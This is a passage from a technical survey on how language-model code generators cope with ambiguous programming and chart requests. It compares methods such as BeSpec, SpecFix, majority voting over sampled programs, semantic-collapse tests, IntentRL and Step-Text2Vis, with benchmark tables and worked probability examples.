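BeSpec plans before it codes, but it also uses trial programs to find gaps in the plan. It still returns one program based on one final specification.

Xu and colleagues compared BeSpec with nine other methods on four collections of programming problems, scoring two of the collections with both the original tests and a stricter set. The table shows the mean pass@1 over the six sets of results, in percent, for BeSpec and five of the other methods.

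| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 19.2 | 20.3 | 50.7 |
| Structured chain-of-thought | 27.7 | 21.1 | 49.0 |
| Self-Repair, which revises code after running it | 30.6 | 27.7 | 55.9 |
| PairCoder, with one agent planning and one coding | 34.6 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| Specine, which infers the specification behind a program and corrects it | 35.6 | 34.8 | 63.4 |
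| BeSpec | 44.0 | 41.3 | 70.6 |

The other four (Self-Collaboration, AgentCoder, µFiX and SpecFix) scored between direct generation and the best competing method on all three models. BeSpec's gains took 60,300 to 122,100 tokens per problem, depending on the model, compared with 1,400 to 3,500 for direct generation.

Writing the specification down contributed little by itself, and most of the benefit came from testing the model's understanding against running programs. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the clauses and then a program, without behaviour checks, its mean pass@1 was about 28.1%, almost the same as with structured chain-of-thought. With the checks and only two programs in the pool, it was about 38.8%.

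The corrections weren't always right. In an audit of 40 problems per model, Xu and colleagues found 55 improvements to specifications and 12 wrong fixes. In 10 of the 120 runs, all the candidate programs were based on the same misreading, and a worked example exposed the error each time.

A request for a sales chart comes with no worked example. BeSpec could write one check that expects the North's January total of 600 and another that expects its average of 200, and nothing in the request would show which is correct. Agreement among the programs would mostly reflect the model's usual choice. The contest problems were easier in this respect because their long statements often contain enough clues to recover the intended interpretation. Nobody had deliberately removed details from them, so the results in the table reflect both better problem-solving and better handling of gaps.

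That also limits what the table's top two rows show about chain-of-thought. Planning raised Qwen3-Coder's score by 8.5 points and GLM's by 0.8, but lowered GPT-5-mini's by 1.7. More than half of Qwen's gain came from one collection, CodeContests. GPT-5-mini improved from 72.3% to 74.7% on one set of tests and fell from 46.1% to 39.4% on another. A plan can evidently help or hurt, but these results don't measure how often it changed the interpretation.

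### Reasoning models on ambiguous tasks

The models tested on Orchid, the benchmark that pairs clear tasks with ambiguous rewrites, include two of the same size from the same developer. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose one. The table gives their pass@1 (%) on the original tasks and the change, in percentage points, for each kind of ambiguity.

| Tasks | Model | Original | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
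|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | V3 | 81.2 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −7.1 | −11.5 |
| HumanEval+ | R1 | 77.7 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −4.0 | −4.4 |
| BigCodeBench, checked | V3 | 48.1 | −8.8 | −0.4 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| BigCodeBench, checked | R1 | 33.9 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −10.1 | −2.3 |
| BigCodeBench, unchecked | V3 | 50.0 | −3.7 | −2.1 | −7.5 | −5.0 |
| BigCodeBench, unchecked | R1 | 31.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −9.7 | −2.8 |

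On HumanEval+, every kind of ambiguity lowered R1's score less than V3's, and on vague tasks R1 overtook V3, 73.3% to 69.8%. On BigCodeBench, semantic ambiguity lowered R1's score more than V3's, even though R1 started from a much lower score. On the unchecked tasks, semantic ambiguity reduced R1's successes by 31% and V3's by 15%.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. R1 and V3 were trained differently after their initial phase, and R1 scored 14 to 19 points lower than V3 on BigCodeBench even when the tasks were clear. V3 also wrote the ambiguous versions of the tasks, which may have made them easier or harder for V3. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured how often a model's repeated answers behaved differently, but they didn't include R1 in that test. Its smaller losses on HumanEval+ could therefore come from more consistent answers or from better guesses. The structure of the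 prompt may matter more than the type of model. Akli and colleagues tested ten models, including two reasoning models, and found that robustness to missing details depended on prompt structure rather than on model size or architecture.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *ClarifyCodeBench* by turning reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two annotators had deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems. With the full descriptions, reasoning raised pass@1 from 48.8% to 50.0%. With the incomplete ones, it lowered pass@1 from 38.2% to 34.3%. The model could ask questions with or without reasoning but rarely did, averaging 0.29 per problem without reasoning and 0.24 with it. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps after the model has committed to an interpretation.

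That explanation fits the figures, but the drop is only about 16 problems, and chance could account for some of it. The two conditions also had different output limits, 1,024 tokens without reasoning and 8,192 with it. Some of the failures on incomplete descriptions also weren't misinterpretations. One problem asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and the annotators had removed the worked example in which "ABC" becomes "ABCBA". A model's program returned "ABCCBA", one letter too long, even though the request still included the word "shortest".

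## Sampling the same request repeatedly

A model that makes one plan commits to one interpretation before it writes any code. *Repeated sampling* means giving the model the same prompt several times and collecting the outputs, called *candidate programs*. For "Plot monthly sales by region", some candidates might plot totals and others averages. A system can return one of them or treat the disagreement as a sign that the request was ambiguous.

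### Grouping programs by behaviour

Two programs can look different and still do the same thing, so comparing their text isn't much use. *Semantic clustering* groups programs that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs:

```python
from collections import defaultdict

clusters = defaultdict(list)
for program in programs:
    outputs = tuple(repr(program(x)) for x in test_inputs)
    clusters[outputs].append(program)
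```

The clusters depend on the test inputs as well as on the programs. Suppose seven of ten programs for the sales request add up the revenue and three average it. On the earlier January data, the seven return 600 for the North and 500 for the South, and the three return 200 and 500, so there are two clusters. If each region in the test data had made exactly one sale a month, the total would equal the average and all ten programs would be in one cluster.

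In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) generate the inputs in two stages. A language model writes a few varied and difficult ones, and then a simple routine makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They warn that the method doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input and has limits for code that returns no output.

Charts pose the same problem because a plotting program usually draws a picture and returns nothing useful. Comparing the pictures would separate charts that differ only in colour, while comparing the tables they were drawn from would group a line chart with a bar chart of the same totals.

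### Coverage and majority voting

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one candidate program matches the intended interpretation. If each sample matches it with probability p, then k independent samples give

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the model chooses among three interpretations with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the user wants the first. The chance that at least one of three independent samples follows that interpretation is 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. But the user needs one program, and picking one of the three at random gives the right interpretation 40% of the time, the same as sampling once.

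*Majority selection* returns a program from the largest cluster. Richter and Papadakis list several systems that work on this principle, including AlphaCode, which was built for programming contests. With three samples, the intended interpretation wins if it appears at least twice. If all three samples differ, a random tie-break picks it a third of the time:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ + ⅓ × (6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.288 + 0.064 + 0.072 = 42.4%

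If the user wanted one of the interpretations with probability 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.189 + 0.027 + 0.072 = 28.8%.

| Method | Intended interpretation has probability 0.4 | Intended interpretation has probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 40% | 30% |
| Majority vote among three | 42.4% | 28.8% |
| At least one of three is right | 78.4% | 65.7% |

Voting helps slightly when the user wants the interpretation the model is most likely to produce, and hurts slightly otherwise. The difference grows with more samples. With enough samples, voting almost always selects the interpretation with probability 0.4, regardless of which one the user wants.

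Voting is better at removing coding mistakes than misinterpretations, because correct programs all behave alike while faulty ones tend to fail in different ways. Programs that share a misinterpretation can also behave alike, as when ten programs all correctly compute averages for a user who wanted totals. When the programs differ only in interpretation, voting has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, since both favour the model's usual choice, but voting requires generating k programs instead of one.

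*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) measured voting and coverage on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the two benchmarks with more tests. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o's pass rate was 82.0% with one program and 83.5% with a vote among 20, while at least one program out of ten was correct on 91.5% of the tasks. Across three models and both benchmarks, voting added 0.2 to 1.8 points to the single-program score, while the share of tasks with at least one correct program was 2.4 to 9.4 points higher than that score. The candidates often included a correct program that voting didn't select. Identifying it takes further evidence, such as a worked example, a test or the user's own choice.

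### Using disagreement as a warning

ClarifyGPT samples several programs and compares their outputs to decide whether to ask the user a question. If the outputs are identical, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it clusters the programs by output, takes one from each cluster, and has the model write clarifying questions based on the differences. With GPT-4, this check flagged 140 of the 427 problems in a hand-checked version of MBPP as unclear.

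A flag doesn't prove that the request has two interpretations. Programs also disagree when the task is hard, or when one of them mishandles an empty list. What disagreement does establish is that some of the programs are wrong, provided that the task has only one right answer. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound on the model's error rate. They define two probabilities for a given task:

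- *Incoherence*, I, is the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen test input.
- *Error*, E, is the chance that one sampled program gives the wrong output on such an input.

The paper proves that I ≤ 2E, where I (incoherence) is the chance that two programs give different outputs and E (error) is the chance that a program is wrong. If two programs give different outputs, at least one must be wrong, and the chance of that is at most E + E. The error is therefore at least half the incoherence, which can be estimated without knowing the right answer.

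Suppose the three interpretations have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and give different outputs on every test input. Two samples agree with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, so the incoherence is 0.66 and the error is at least 33%. The true error is 60% if the user wanted the most common interpretation and 70% otherwise. The bound holds in both cases, but it doesn't show which interpretation is right. If the model always plots averages for a user who wants totals, the incoherence and the bound are both zero even though the code is wrong.

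The proof also assumes that every input has a single correct output. That assumption fails when a manager would accept either a line chart or a bar chart, because two charts can then differ without either being wrong. The guarantee of no false alarms that Valentin and colleagues claim for their method therefore doesn't apply to requests where the user would accept more than one output.

A longer version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives results for each of 16 models. With ten programs per task, disagreement exposed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. The rate varied widely between models. On HumanEval, it was 92% for the small model Llama 3 8B but 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which made far fewer errors but tended to repeat them. Agreement was weak evidence of correctness, as the average error on MBPP was 19%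 on tasks where the samples agreed, compared with 30% overall.

Sampling more programs or raising the temperature exposed more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with 50, while the cost of running the benchmark rose from about $1.76 to $8.81 and then $43.95. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost.

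### SpecFix: rewriting the description

SpecFix, the system Jia and colleagues built, tries to remove the ambiguity by changing the task description. It measures disagreement by *semantic entropy*, which is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of programs in each cluster. The entropy is zero when all the programs behave alike, and about 1.09 (with natural logarithms) for shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. SpecFix works as follows:

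1. It samples 20 programs and clusters them by behaviour.
2. It runs them on any worked examples in the description.
3. If some clusters match every example, it selects the largest of these. If none does, it takes a program from the largest cluster overall and has the model repair it to fit the examples.
4. It shows the model the selected and rejected programs and asks for a small change to the description that allows only the selected behaviour.
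5. It samples again from the new description, and keeps the change if the programs agree more and fit the examples better. It repeats the process up to three times.

One task asks for a program that must "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels. The other 90% swapped the case of the consonants alone, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong behaviour. The task's worked example matched the behaviour of the 10%, and SpecFix selected that group. It then added the word "Additionally" to the description, after which all of the model's programs were correct.

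SpecFix changed 23.9% of the descriptions. On those, pass@1 rose from 46.4% to 61.4%, averaged over three models and two benchmarks. Over all tasks, it rose from 81.8% to 85.4%. Descriptions repaired with one model also improved other models' results by 9.6% on average, which suggests that many of the repairs fixed real faults in the wording.

Most of SpecFix's benefit came from the worked examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing disagreement alone improved pass@1 by 0.9%, improving the fit to the examples alone improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. Jia and colleagues also tried simply asking each model to find ambiguities and resolve them in the most likely way. Disagreement fell in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, but pass@1 fell in all six. Rewriting a description can therefore reduce disagreement while moving the description further from what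 the user wanted. When a request has no worked example, as in the sales case, SpecFix, like BeSpec, has little evidence of what the user wanted, and it would tend to write the model's most common interpretation into the request.

In another case, all the samples agreed on the wrong interpretation. The task was to delete "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean deleting every copy or keeping the first. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first, but the worked example showed every copy being deleted. Without that example, the agreement would have suggested that the request was clear.

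### When every sample agrees on the wrong program

Richter and Papadakis use the term *semantic collapse* for cases where repeated samples all behave alike even though the request allows several behaviours. The collapse is *benign* if the shared behaviour is the intended one and *detrimental* if it isn't. Because the samples agree in both cases, telling the two kinds of collapse apart requires separate information about what the user wanted.

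Their test for collapse draws programs one at a time. It compares each new program with the first and stops as soon as one behaves differently, since a second behaviour rules out collapse. If the sampling budget runs out first, it records the task as collapsed. The budget needed is

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

Here ε is the largest acceptable chance that the next program would behave differently, and δ is the risk of being wrong about that. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 29 samples. If 10% of the model's programs behaved differently, 29 samples would all miss them with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, while ten samples would miss them 35% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.01 takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples per task.

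Even 300 matching programs would only show that the model rarely writes anything else. How often samples match also depends heavily on temperature. With the earlier probabilities for `sum`, the chance that ten samples all use it is about 3% at temperature 1 and 87% at 0.2, although the request is equally ambiguous at both temperatures.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.8, usually generating ten programs per task. They used the original tasks from MBPP+, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, and the rewritten versions from Larbi and colleagues and from Akli and colleagues. On the original tasks, detrimental collapse affected just over 3% of HumanEval+ tasks, 10–16% of MBPP+ tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. The table gives the rates for GPT-4.1-mini, as percentages of tasks.

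| Rewritten tasks | Detrimental collapse before rewriting | Detrimental collapse after rewriting | All collapse after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 11.1 | 23.0 | 50.3 |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 11.1 | 32.3 | 56.1 |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.1 | 49.7 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 3.0 | 11.0 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4 | 31.9 | 53.3 |

When all ten programs agreed on an ambiguous MBPP+ task, they were wrong nearly half the time. Across the three models, rewriting the task descriptions multiplied the rate of detrimental collapse on MBPP+ by 1.45 to 5.53, bringing it to between 23% and 55% of tasks. On HumanEval+, the increase was 1.07 to 3.67 times. Rewriting made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, whose long descriptions often supply a missing detail.

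Not all of these failures are misinterpretations, because detrimental collapse covers any wrong behaviour that the samples share. Richter and Papadakis attribute the high rate on LiveCodeBench partly to the difficulty of the problems. The contradictory tasks, which aren't underspecified, also raise the top of the MBPP+ range. The best evidence on underspecification comes from the ambiguous and incomplete versions of MBPP+, where the rate for GPT-4.1-mini doubled or tripled.

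Collapse also limits how much extra samples can improve coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 44.0% of the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks with one program. If its chance of success had been 44% on every task, at least one of 25 programs would almost certainly have been right. In fact, at least one of the 25 passed on only 52.1% of tasks, compared with 85.2% for the original descriptions. On many tasks, each sample's chance of being right must have been close to zero, so drawing more samples would help little.

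These failures matter for any system that asks a question only when its samples disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT, using GPT-4.1-mini and a second model that knew the intended program and answered the questions. The answers raised the pass rate, but on between 11.0% and 49.7% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, the system wrote a wrong program without asking any questions.

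Many tasks that did trigger questions also ended with wrong programs. On ambiguous MBPP+, detrimental collapse, in which the samples agree on a wrong program, rose from 23.0% of tasks before any questions to 37.3% after one and 48.7% by the end. The other 51.3% passed, so no disagreement remained. Many of the collapsed tasks had wrong programs from the start and moved from disagreement to a shared mistake, so the rise doesn't mean that the questions did harm. The questions come from differences among the samples, so they can miss the main misunderstanding. For example, if two wrong programs differ only on an empty list, the model asks about empty lists instead of the error they share.

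### How disagreement can rise while many tasks still collapse

Other results seem to show the opposite. On Orchid, Yang, Hu and colleagues measured a *conflict rate*, the share of pairs of programs for the same task whose results differ on at least one test. Each task had five programs, and therefore ten pairs. The table gives the average rates (%) for the tasks based on HumanEval+.

| Model | Original tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
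|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 23.96 | 38.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.67 | 22.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 17.45 |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.83 | 21.16 |
| GPT-4 | 14.09 | 28.29 |

Ambiguity roughly doubled GPT-4's average conflict rate, from 14.09% to 28.29%, but an average can double even when most tasks show no conflict. Suppose that whenever GPT-4's five programs disagreed, they split three to two, so that six of the ten pairs conflicted. About 23% of tasks would then have had a split without ambiguity, and about 47% with it. On the other 53% of ambiguous tasks, all five programs would still have had identical test results. The real splits were surely more varied, and Yang, Hu and colleagues don't report how many tasks had none, but the example shows how both findings can be true. Richter and Papadakis found both effects. Underspecification made Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs 2.79 times as inconsistent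 on average, yet ten samples still collapsed on 50–73% of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks, depending on the model and the type of rewrite.

Extra samples had mixed effects on Orchid too. On vague HumanEval+ tasks, Qwen-2.5-Coder's loss relative to the clear tasks shrank from 9.2 points with one program to 6.1 with five. GPT-4's loss grew from 12.6 to 16.5, because five attempts helped more on the clear tasks than on the vague ones. If ambiguity only spread a model's programs over several interpretations, five attempts should recover much of what one attempt loses.

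Different models also disagree with one another. On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, responses pooled from five models conflicted in 57.28% of pairs when the wording was ambiguous, compared with 24% to 48% within single models. Sampling from several models might therefore produce interpretations that a single model never writes. But it would also add more plain mistakes, since the pooled responses conflicted in 51.04% of pairs even on the original tasks.

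### Formalising a task in two languages

Another way to break up a false consensus is to change the form of the model's answer. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write formal specifications instead of programs. A formal specification is a logical formula that defines the acceptable outputs for each input. A program called a solver can often prove whether two such formulas allow exactly the same outputs, so the comparison doesn't depend on a choice of test inputs.

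Voting on specifications has the weakness shown in the arithmetic above. One HumanEval task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Out of 30 specifications from the model Qwen3.6-Flash, five were correct, but eight made the same error of also allowing −1 when such a position existed, so a vote picked the incorrect version.

The method of Dai and colleagues tries to make a shared error less likely:

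1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard logical language.
2. An algorithm cuts them into fragments and builds two small languages from the pieces. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but each formula has a different structure in the two, so the model can't translate it piece by piece.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

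Changing the language made shared errors somewhat less common. Among pairs of wrong specifications on HumanEval+, 25.2% had the same meaning when the model wrote both in the standard language, compared with 21.9% across the two new languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, 50.4% of the specifications the method accepted were correct, compared with 26.4% for voting. However, the method accepted a specification for only 8.8% of the tasks, while voting accepted one for 48.8%. Only 13.0% of the tasks had a correct specification among the initial samples, so voting must have accepted wrong ones for most of the tasks it covered.

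The method also revealed that one HumanEval task leaves a case undefined. The task asks whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word ("bca" is a rotation of "abc"), but the description doesn't say what to return when the word to look for is empty. In the standard language, 13 of 22 valid specifications required "true" for an empty word and two required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of ten required "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". The results from either new language alone would have looked like a confident answer, but the conflict between them shows what to ask the user. Dai and colleagues found this case while inspecting results by hand, and they haven't measured how often such a conflict comes from an ambiguous request rather than a badly written formula.

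## Asking the model for distinct interpretations

Repeated samples can all follow the same interpretation because the model generates each one independently. A user can instead request several interpretations in a single response, with a program for each. The model then writes each interpretation with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

### Independent samples and a single list

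The chance that three independent samples follow interpretations i₁, i₂ and i₃, in that order, is

P(i₁ | request) × P(i₂ | request) × P(i₃ | request)

For a list written in one response, each term also depends on the entries before it:

P(i₁ | request) × P(i₂ | request, i₁) × P(i₃ | request, i₁, i₂)

In the earlier temperature example, the model wrote `sum` about 98.6% of the time at temperature 0.2. Three independent samples would all plot totals about 96% of the time. If a list has to contain different interpretations and already begins with total revenue, the model is much less likely to write total revenue again. For "Plot monthly sales by region", it might produce these three programs:

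```python
groups = df.groupby([df["date"].dt.to_period("M"), "region"])["revenue"]

groups.sum().unstack().plot(ylabel="Total revenue")
groups.mean().unstack().plot(ylabel="Average revenue per sale")
groups.count().unstack().plot(ylabel="Number of sales")
```

On the earlier January data, the North leads in the first and third charts and the South leads in the second.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared independent samples with two ways of building a list of solutions. The model either wrote the whole list in one response or added one entry per call, with the earlier entries in the prompt. On school maths problems, 34.7% of the arithmetic steps in Qwen3-8B's independent solutions were distinct, compared with 64.1% for a list written at once and 79.8% for one built call by call. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 90–91%, but Qwen3-14B's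 fell from 94% with independent samples to 73% with the call-by-call method.

*The Road Less Traveled* (2025) reports a similar result for a path-finding task. Each method produced 500 paths in total, and asking for lists of five or ten paths yielded strategies that 500 separate calls had missed. But both experiments measured different routes to a solution, and each maths problem had only one right answer, so they did not test the separate skill of finding different meanings in a request.

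### Training a model to list interpretations

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model for that skill with a method they call IntentRL. One of their test requests is for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two interpretations need different conditions in SQL, the standard language for database queries:

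```sql
-- The budget applies to both genres
(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20000000

-- The budget applies only to thrillers
genre = 'Horror' OR (genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20000000)
```

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. It works as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason about what the request could mean, then list up to five interpretations with an answer to each. A clear request should get only one.
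2. The model writes 16 responses to each training question.
3. A program compares the listed answers with the dataset's right answers. Two SQL queries match if they return the same result.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model according to the scores.

The score depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

- For an ambiguous question, it is *recall*, the number of right answers found divided by the number that exist.
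- For a clear question, it is *precision*, the number of right answers found divided by the number of answers listed.

Suppose the model lists three answers. If the question is ambiguous and has exactly two right answers, both on the list, the score is 2/2 = 1, and the wrong answer doesn't lower it. If the question is clear and one of the three answers is right, the score is 1/3. Repeating a right answer doesn't raise the score, because each right answer counts only once.

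This training needs a set of correct answers for each question but no written interpretations. It also needs many ambiguous questions. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without that step, the share of ambiguous SQL questions on which the model found every correct answer fell from 74.1% to 9.2%.

The SQL questions come from the Ambrosia dataset, whose test set has 131 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.3 right answers each. The table gives the results on those questions, in percent. The prompted models received the same instructions as IntentRL but no extra training.

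| Model | Recall | Precision | Questions with every right answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 46.2 | 48.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 49.5 | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, prompted | 50.3 | 45.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy example outputs | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with IntentRL | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 |

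If a user is equally likely to want any of the right answers, recall is the chance that the list contains the one they want. That chance would be 82.4% for IntentRL and 50.3% for GPT-5.4. The method also worked on two other small models, Gemma3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each, the share of ambiguous questions on which it found every right answer rose from 2.3% to about 70%.

The comparison favours IntentRL because it had trained on 3,406 other Ambrosia questions. On AmbiQT, a second SQL dataset that it hadn't trained on, its recall was 66.9%, compared with 60.5% for the prompted Qwen3 235B. Its lead in recall was 6 points, down from 36 on Ambrosia, and its precision was 5 points lower than Qwen3's. Much of the gain on Ambrosia probably came from learning that dataset's typical ambiguities. Matching a model almost 60 times its size is still a good result for a 4-billion-parameter model.

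Saparina and Lapata also tested questions about short passages. One passage lists the successive rulers of Silesia, and after a question about Bohemia, the user asks what other state ruled Silesia. The answer could be the state before Bohemia or one of several after it. IntentRL's recall on these ambiguous questions was 78.1%, compared with 66.2% for the best prompted model. On clear questions, it found the right answer 90.9% of the time, but its precision was only 40.7% because it often listed unnecessary alternatives.

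### Whether a list beats repeated sampling

Saparina and Lapata compared repeated sampling with lists of answers, using Qwen3 4B for both. For repeated sampling, they gave the model an ordinary prompt and sampled it up to ten times. The lists had up to five answers and did not describe the interpretations behind them. The table gives percentages for the ambiguous questions.

| Method | SQL: recall | SQL: every answer found | Passages: recall | Passages: every answer found |
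|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 21.2 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.6 |
| Five samples | 24.2 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 17.9 |
| Ten samples | 24.2 | 0.0 | 43.8 | 18.7 |
| One list, no reasoning first | 16.0 | 0.8 | 41.5 | 14.6 |
| One list, reasoning first | 23.8 | 2.3 | 58.5 | 35.8 |
| One list, after IntentRL training | 82.4 | 71.8 | 78.9 | 61.8 |

Going from five samples to ten added nothing on SQL and little on the passages, which is consistent with semantic collapse. On the passages, a list with reasoning was clearly better than ten samples. On SQL, a list was no better than sampling without training, and nearly all of the gain came from training. So showing the model its earlier answers isn't enough if it can't identify other interpretations of the request. The experiment used only a temperature of 0.7, so it doesn't show how much a higher temperature would have improved the samples.

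Describing each interpretation made little difference to how many answers the trained model found. The descriptions mainly help the reader, who may not be able to tell from a query what it assumes. Annotators judged that about nine in ten descriptions fitted their answers.

### Working backwards from a clear chart

To score a list of charts, researchers need to know every chart that would be right. nvBench 2.0, the benchmark of ambiguous chart requests by Luo and colleagues, gets this answer key by starting from a clear chart and making the request vaguer:

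1. The researchers take a clear chart of a data table and break it down into decisions, such as which column to plot and whether to use bars or lines.
2. They make some decisions ambiguous and leave others out. For a chart of film earnings, they might replace the "Local Gross" column with a choice between "Local Gross" and "World Gross", and remove the chart type.
3. A logic solver, a program that finds every combination allowed by a set of rules, lists the valid charts. One rule is that dates must be grouped into periods such as years.
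4. A language model writes a request with the planned gaps, and a second check looks for details that it added by mistake.
5. A language model writes out the reasoning that leads from the request to each valid chart.

One of the resulting requests is for the trend in the mean gross of comedy and action films by year. "Gross" could refer to either of two columns, and a "trend" could be drawn with bars or lines, so there are four valid charts. All four show the mean for the same two genres, grouped by year, because the request specifies these details. The benchmark keeps requests with two to five valid charts.

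The answer key is complete only for the gaps the researchers planted and the rules they gave the solver. If the wording allows another sensible chart, a model that draws it loses marks. The key also doesn't record which chart a particular user wanted.

### Step-Text2Vis

Luo and colleagues used the benchmark to train *Step-Text2Vis*, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It first learned from 6,377 examples to write its reasoning in five steps: select the data, choose chart types, assign columns to axes and colours, choose operations such as averaging, and combine the results into a list of charts. A step can keep several options, such as averaging either gross column.

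The second stage was *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The researchers ran the model on 750 other requests, found the first wrong step in each response and paired it with the correct step. One request in their error analysis is for a bar chart of the games each team played, from a table with one row per player. A wrong step counts the rows, which gives the number of players, while the correct step adds up the column of games played.

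Suppose training has multiplied the probability of the correct step by w and that of the wrong step by l. The loss, which training tries to reduce, can be written as

log(1 + (l/w)ᵝ)

where β is a setting that controls how strongly the loss responds to the ratio. At the start, w and l are both 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.41 once w is twice l. Pairing individual steps lets the model learn where its reasoning went wrong, instead of only that the final charts were wrong.

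The table gives the results on 751 test requests, in percent, when each model could list up to five charts.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted for charts | 46.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted for steps first | 49.2 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted for charts | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted for steps first | 47.9 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted for charts | 47.2 | 89.3 |
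| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted for steps first | 64.1 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to list charts without steps | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Step-Text2Vis | 79.7 | 91.2 |

When a request has more than one valid chart, a single chart can match only one of them, so even a perfect first choice gives a recall of only about 37% on this benchmark. GPT-4o produced a valid first chart 97% of the time but was poor at finding the other valid charts. With up to five charts, its recall rose only to 46.8%. That recall dropped from 64.2% on requests with two valid charts to 39.8% on those with five, while Step-Text2Vis's dropped from 77.4% to 69.8%.

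Most of the gain in recall came from training on requests like those in the benchmark. Writing out steps helped the prompted Qwen model a lot but lowered GPT-4o-mini's recall by 7 points. Step-Text2Vis beat the model trained without steps by 3 points on recall and 11 on precision. But it was also trained on 750 extra requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps or of preference optimisation. The prompted models date from 2024, so newer ones may well list more of the valid charts.

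### Showing, labelling or selecting the results

A system that has several interpretations can show all the versions, return one with its assumption stated, or pass them to a selector.

The 2024 language-model version of NL4DV is a simple example of showing several interpretations. It draws one chart for each column an ambiguous word could mean. Sah and colleagues found that it was accurate on 87.0% of 740 requests, compared with 64.1% for the older, rule-based version, but took about 25 seconds per request instead of 3. The annotators accepted any valid interpretation, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often users would have found the chart they wanted. The one-chart-per-column rule also doesn't call for separate charts of total and average revenue, because the sales table has only one revenue column.

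Showing every version works when there are only a few. Twelve sales charts, for example, are too many to compare, and most of the differences are easy to change later. Showing only the versions with different numbers, such as total revenue, average sale and number of sales, and using one chart type for all of them makes more sense. Each chart also needs a clear label.

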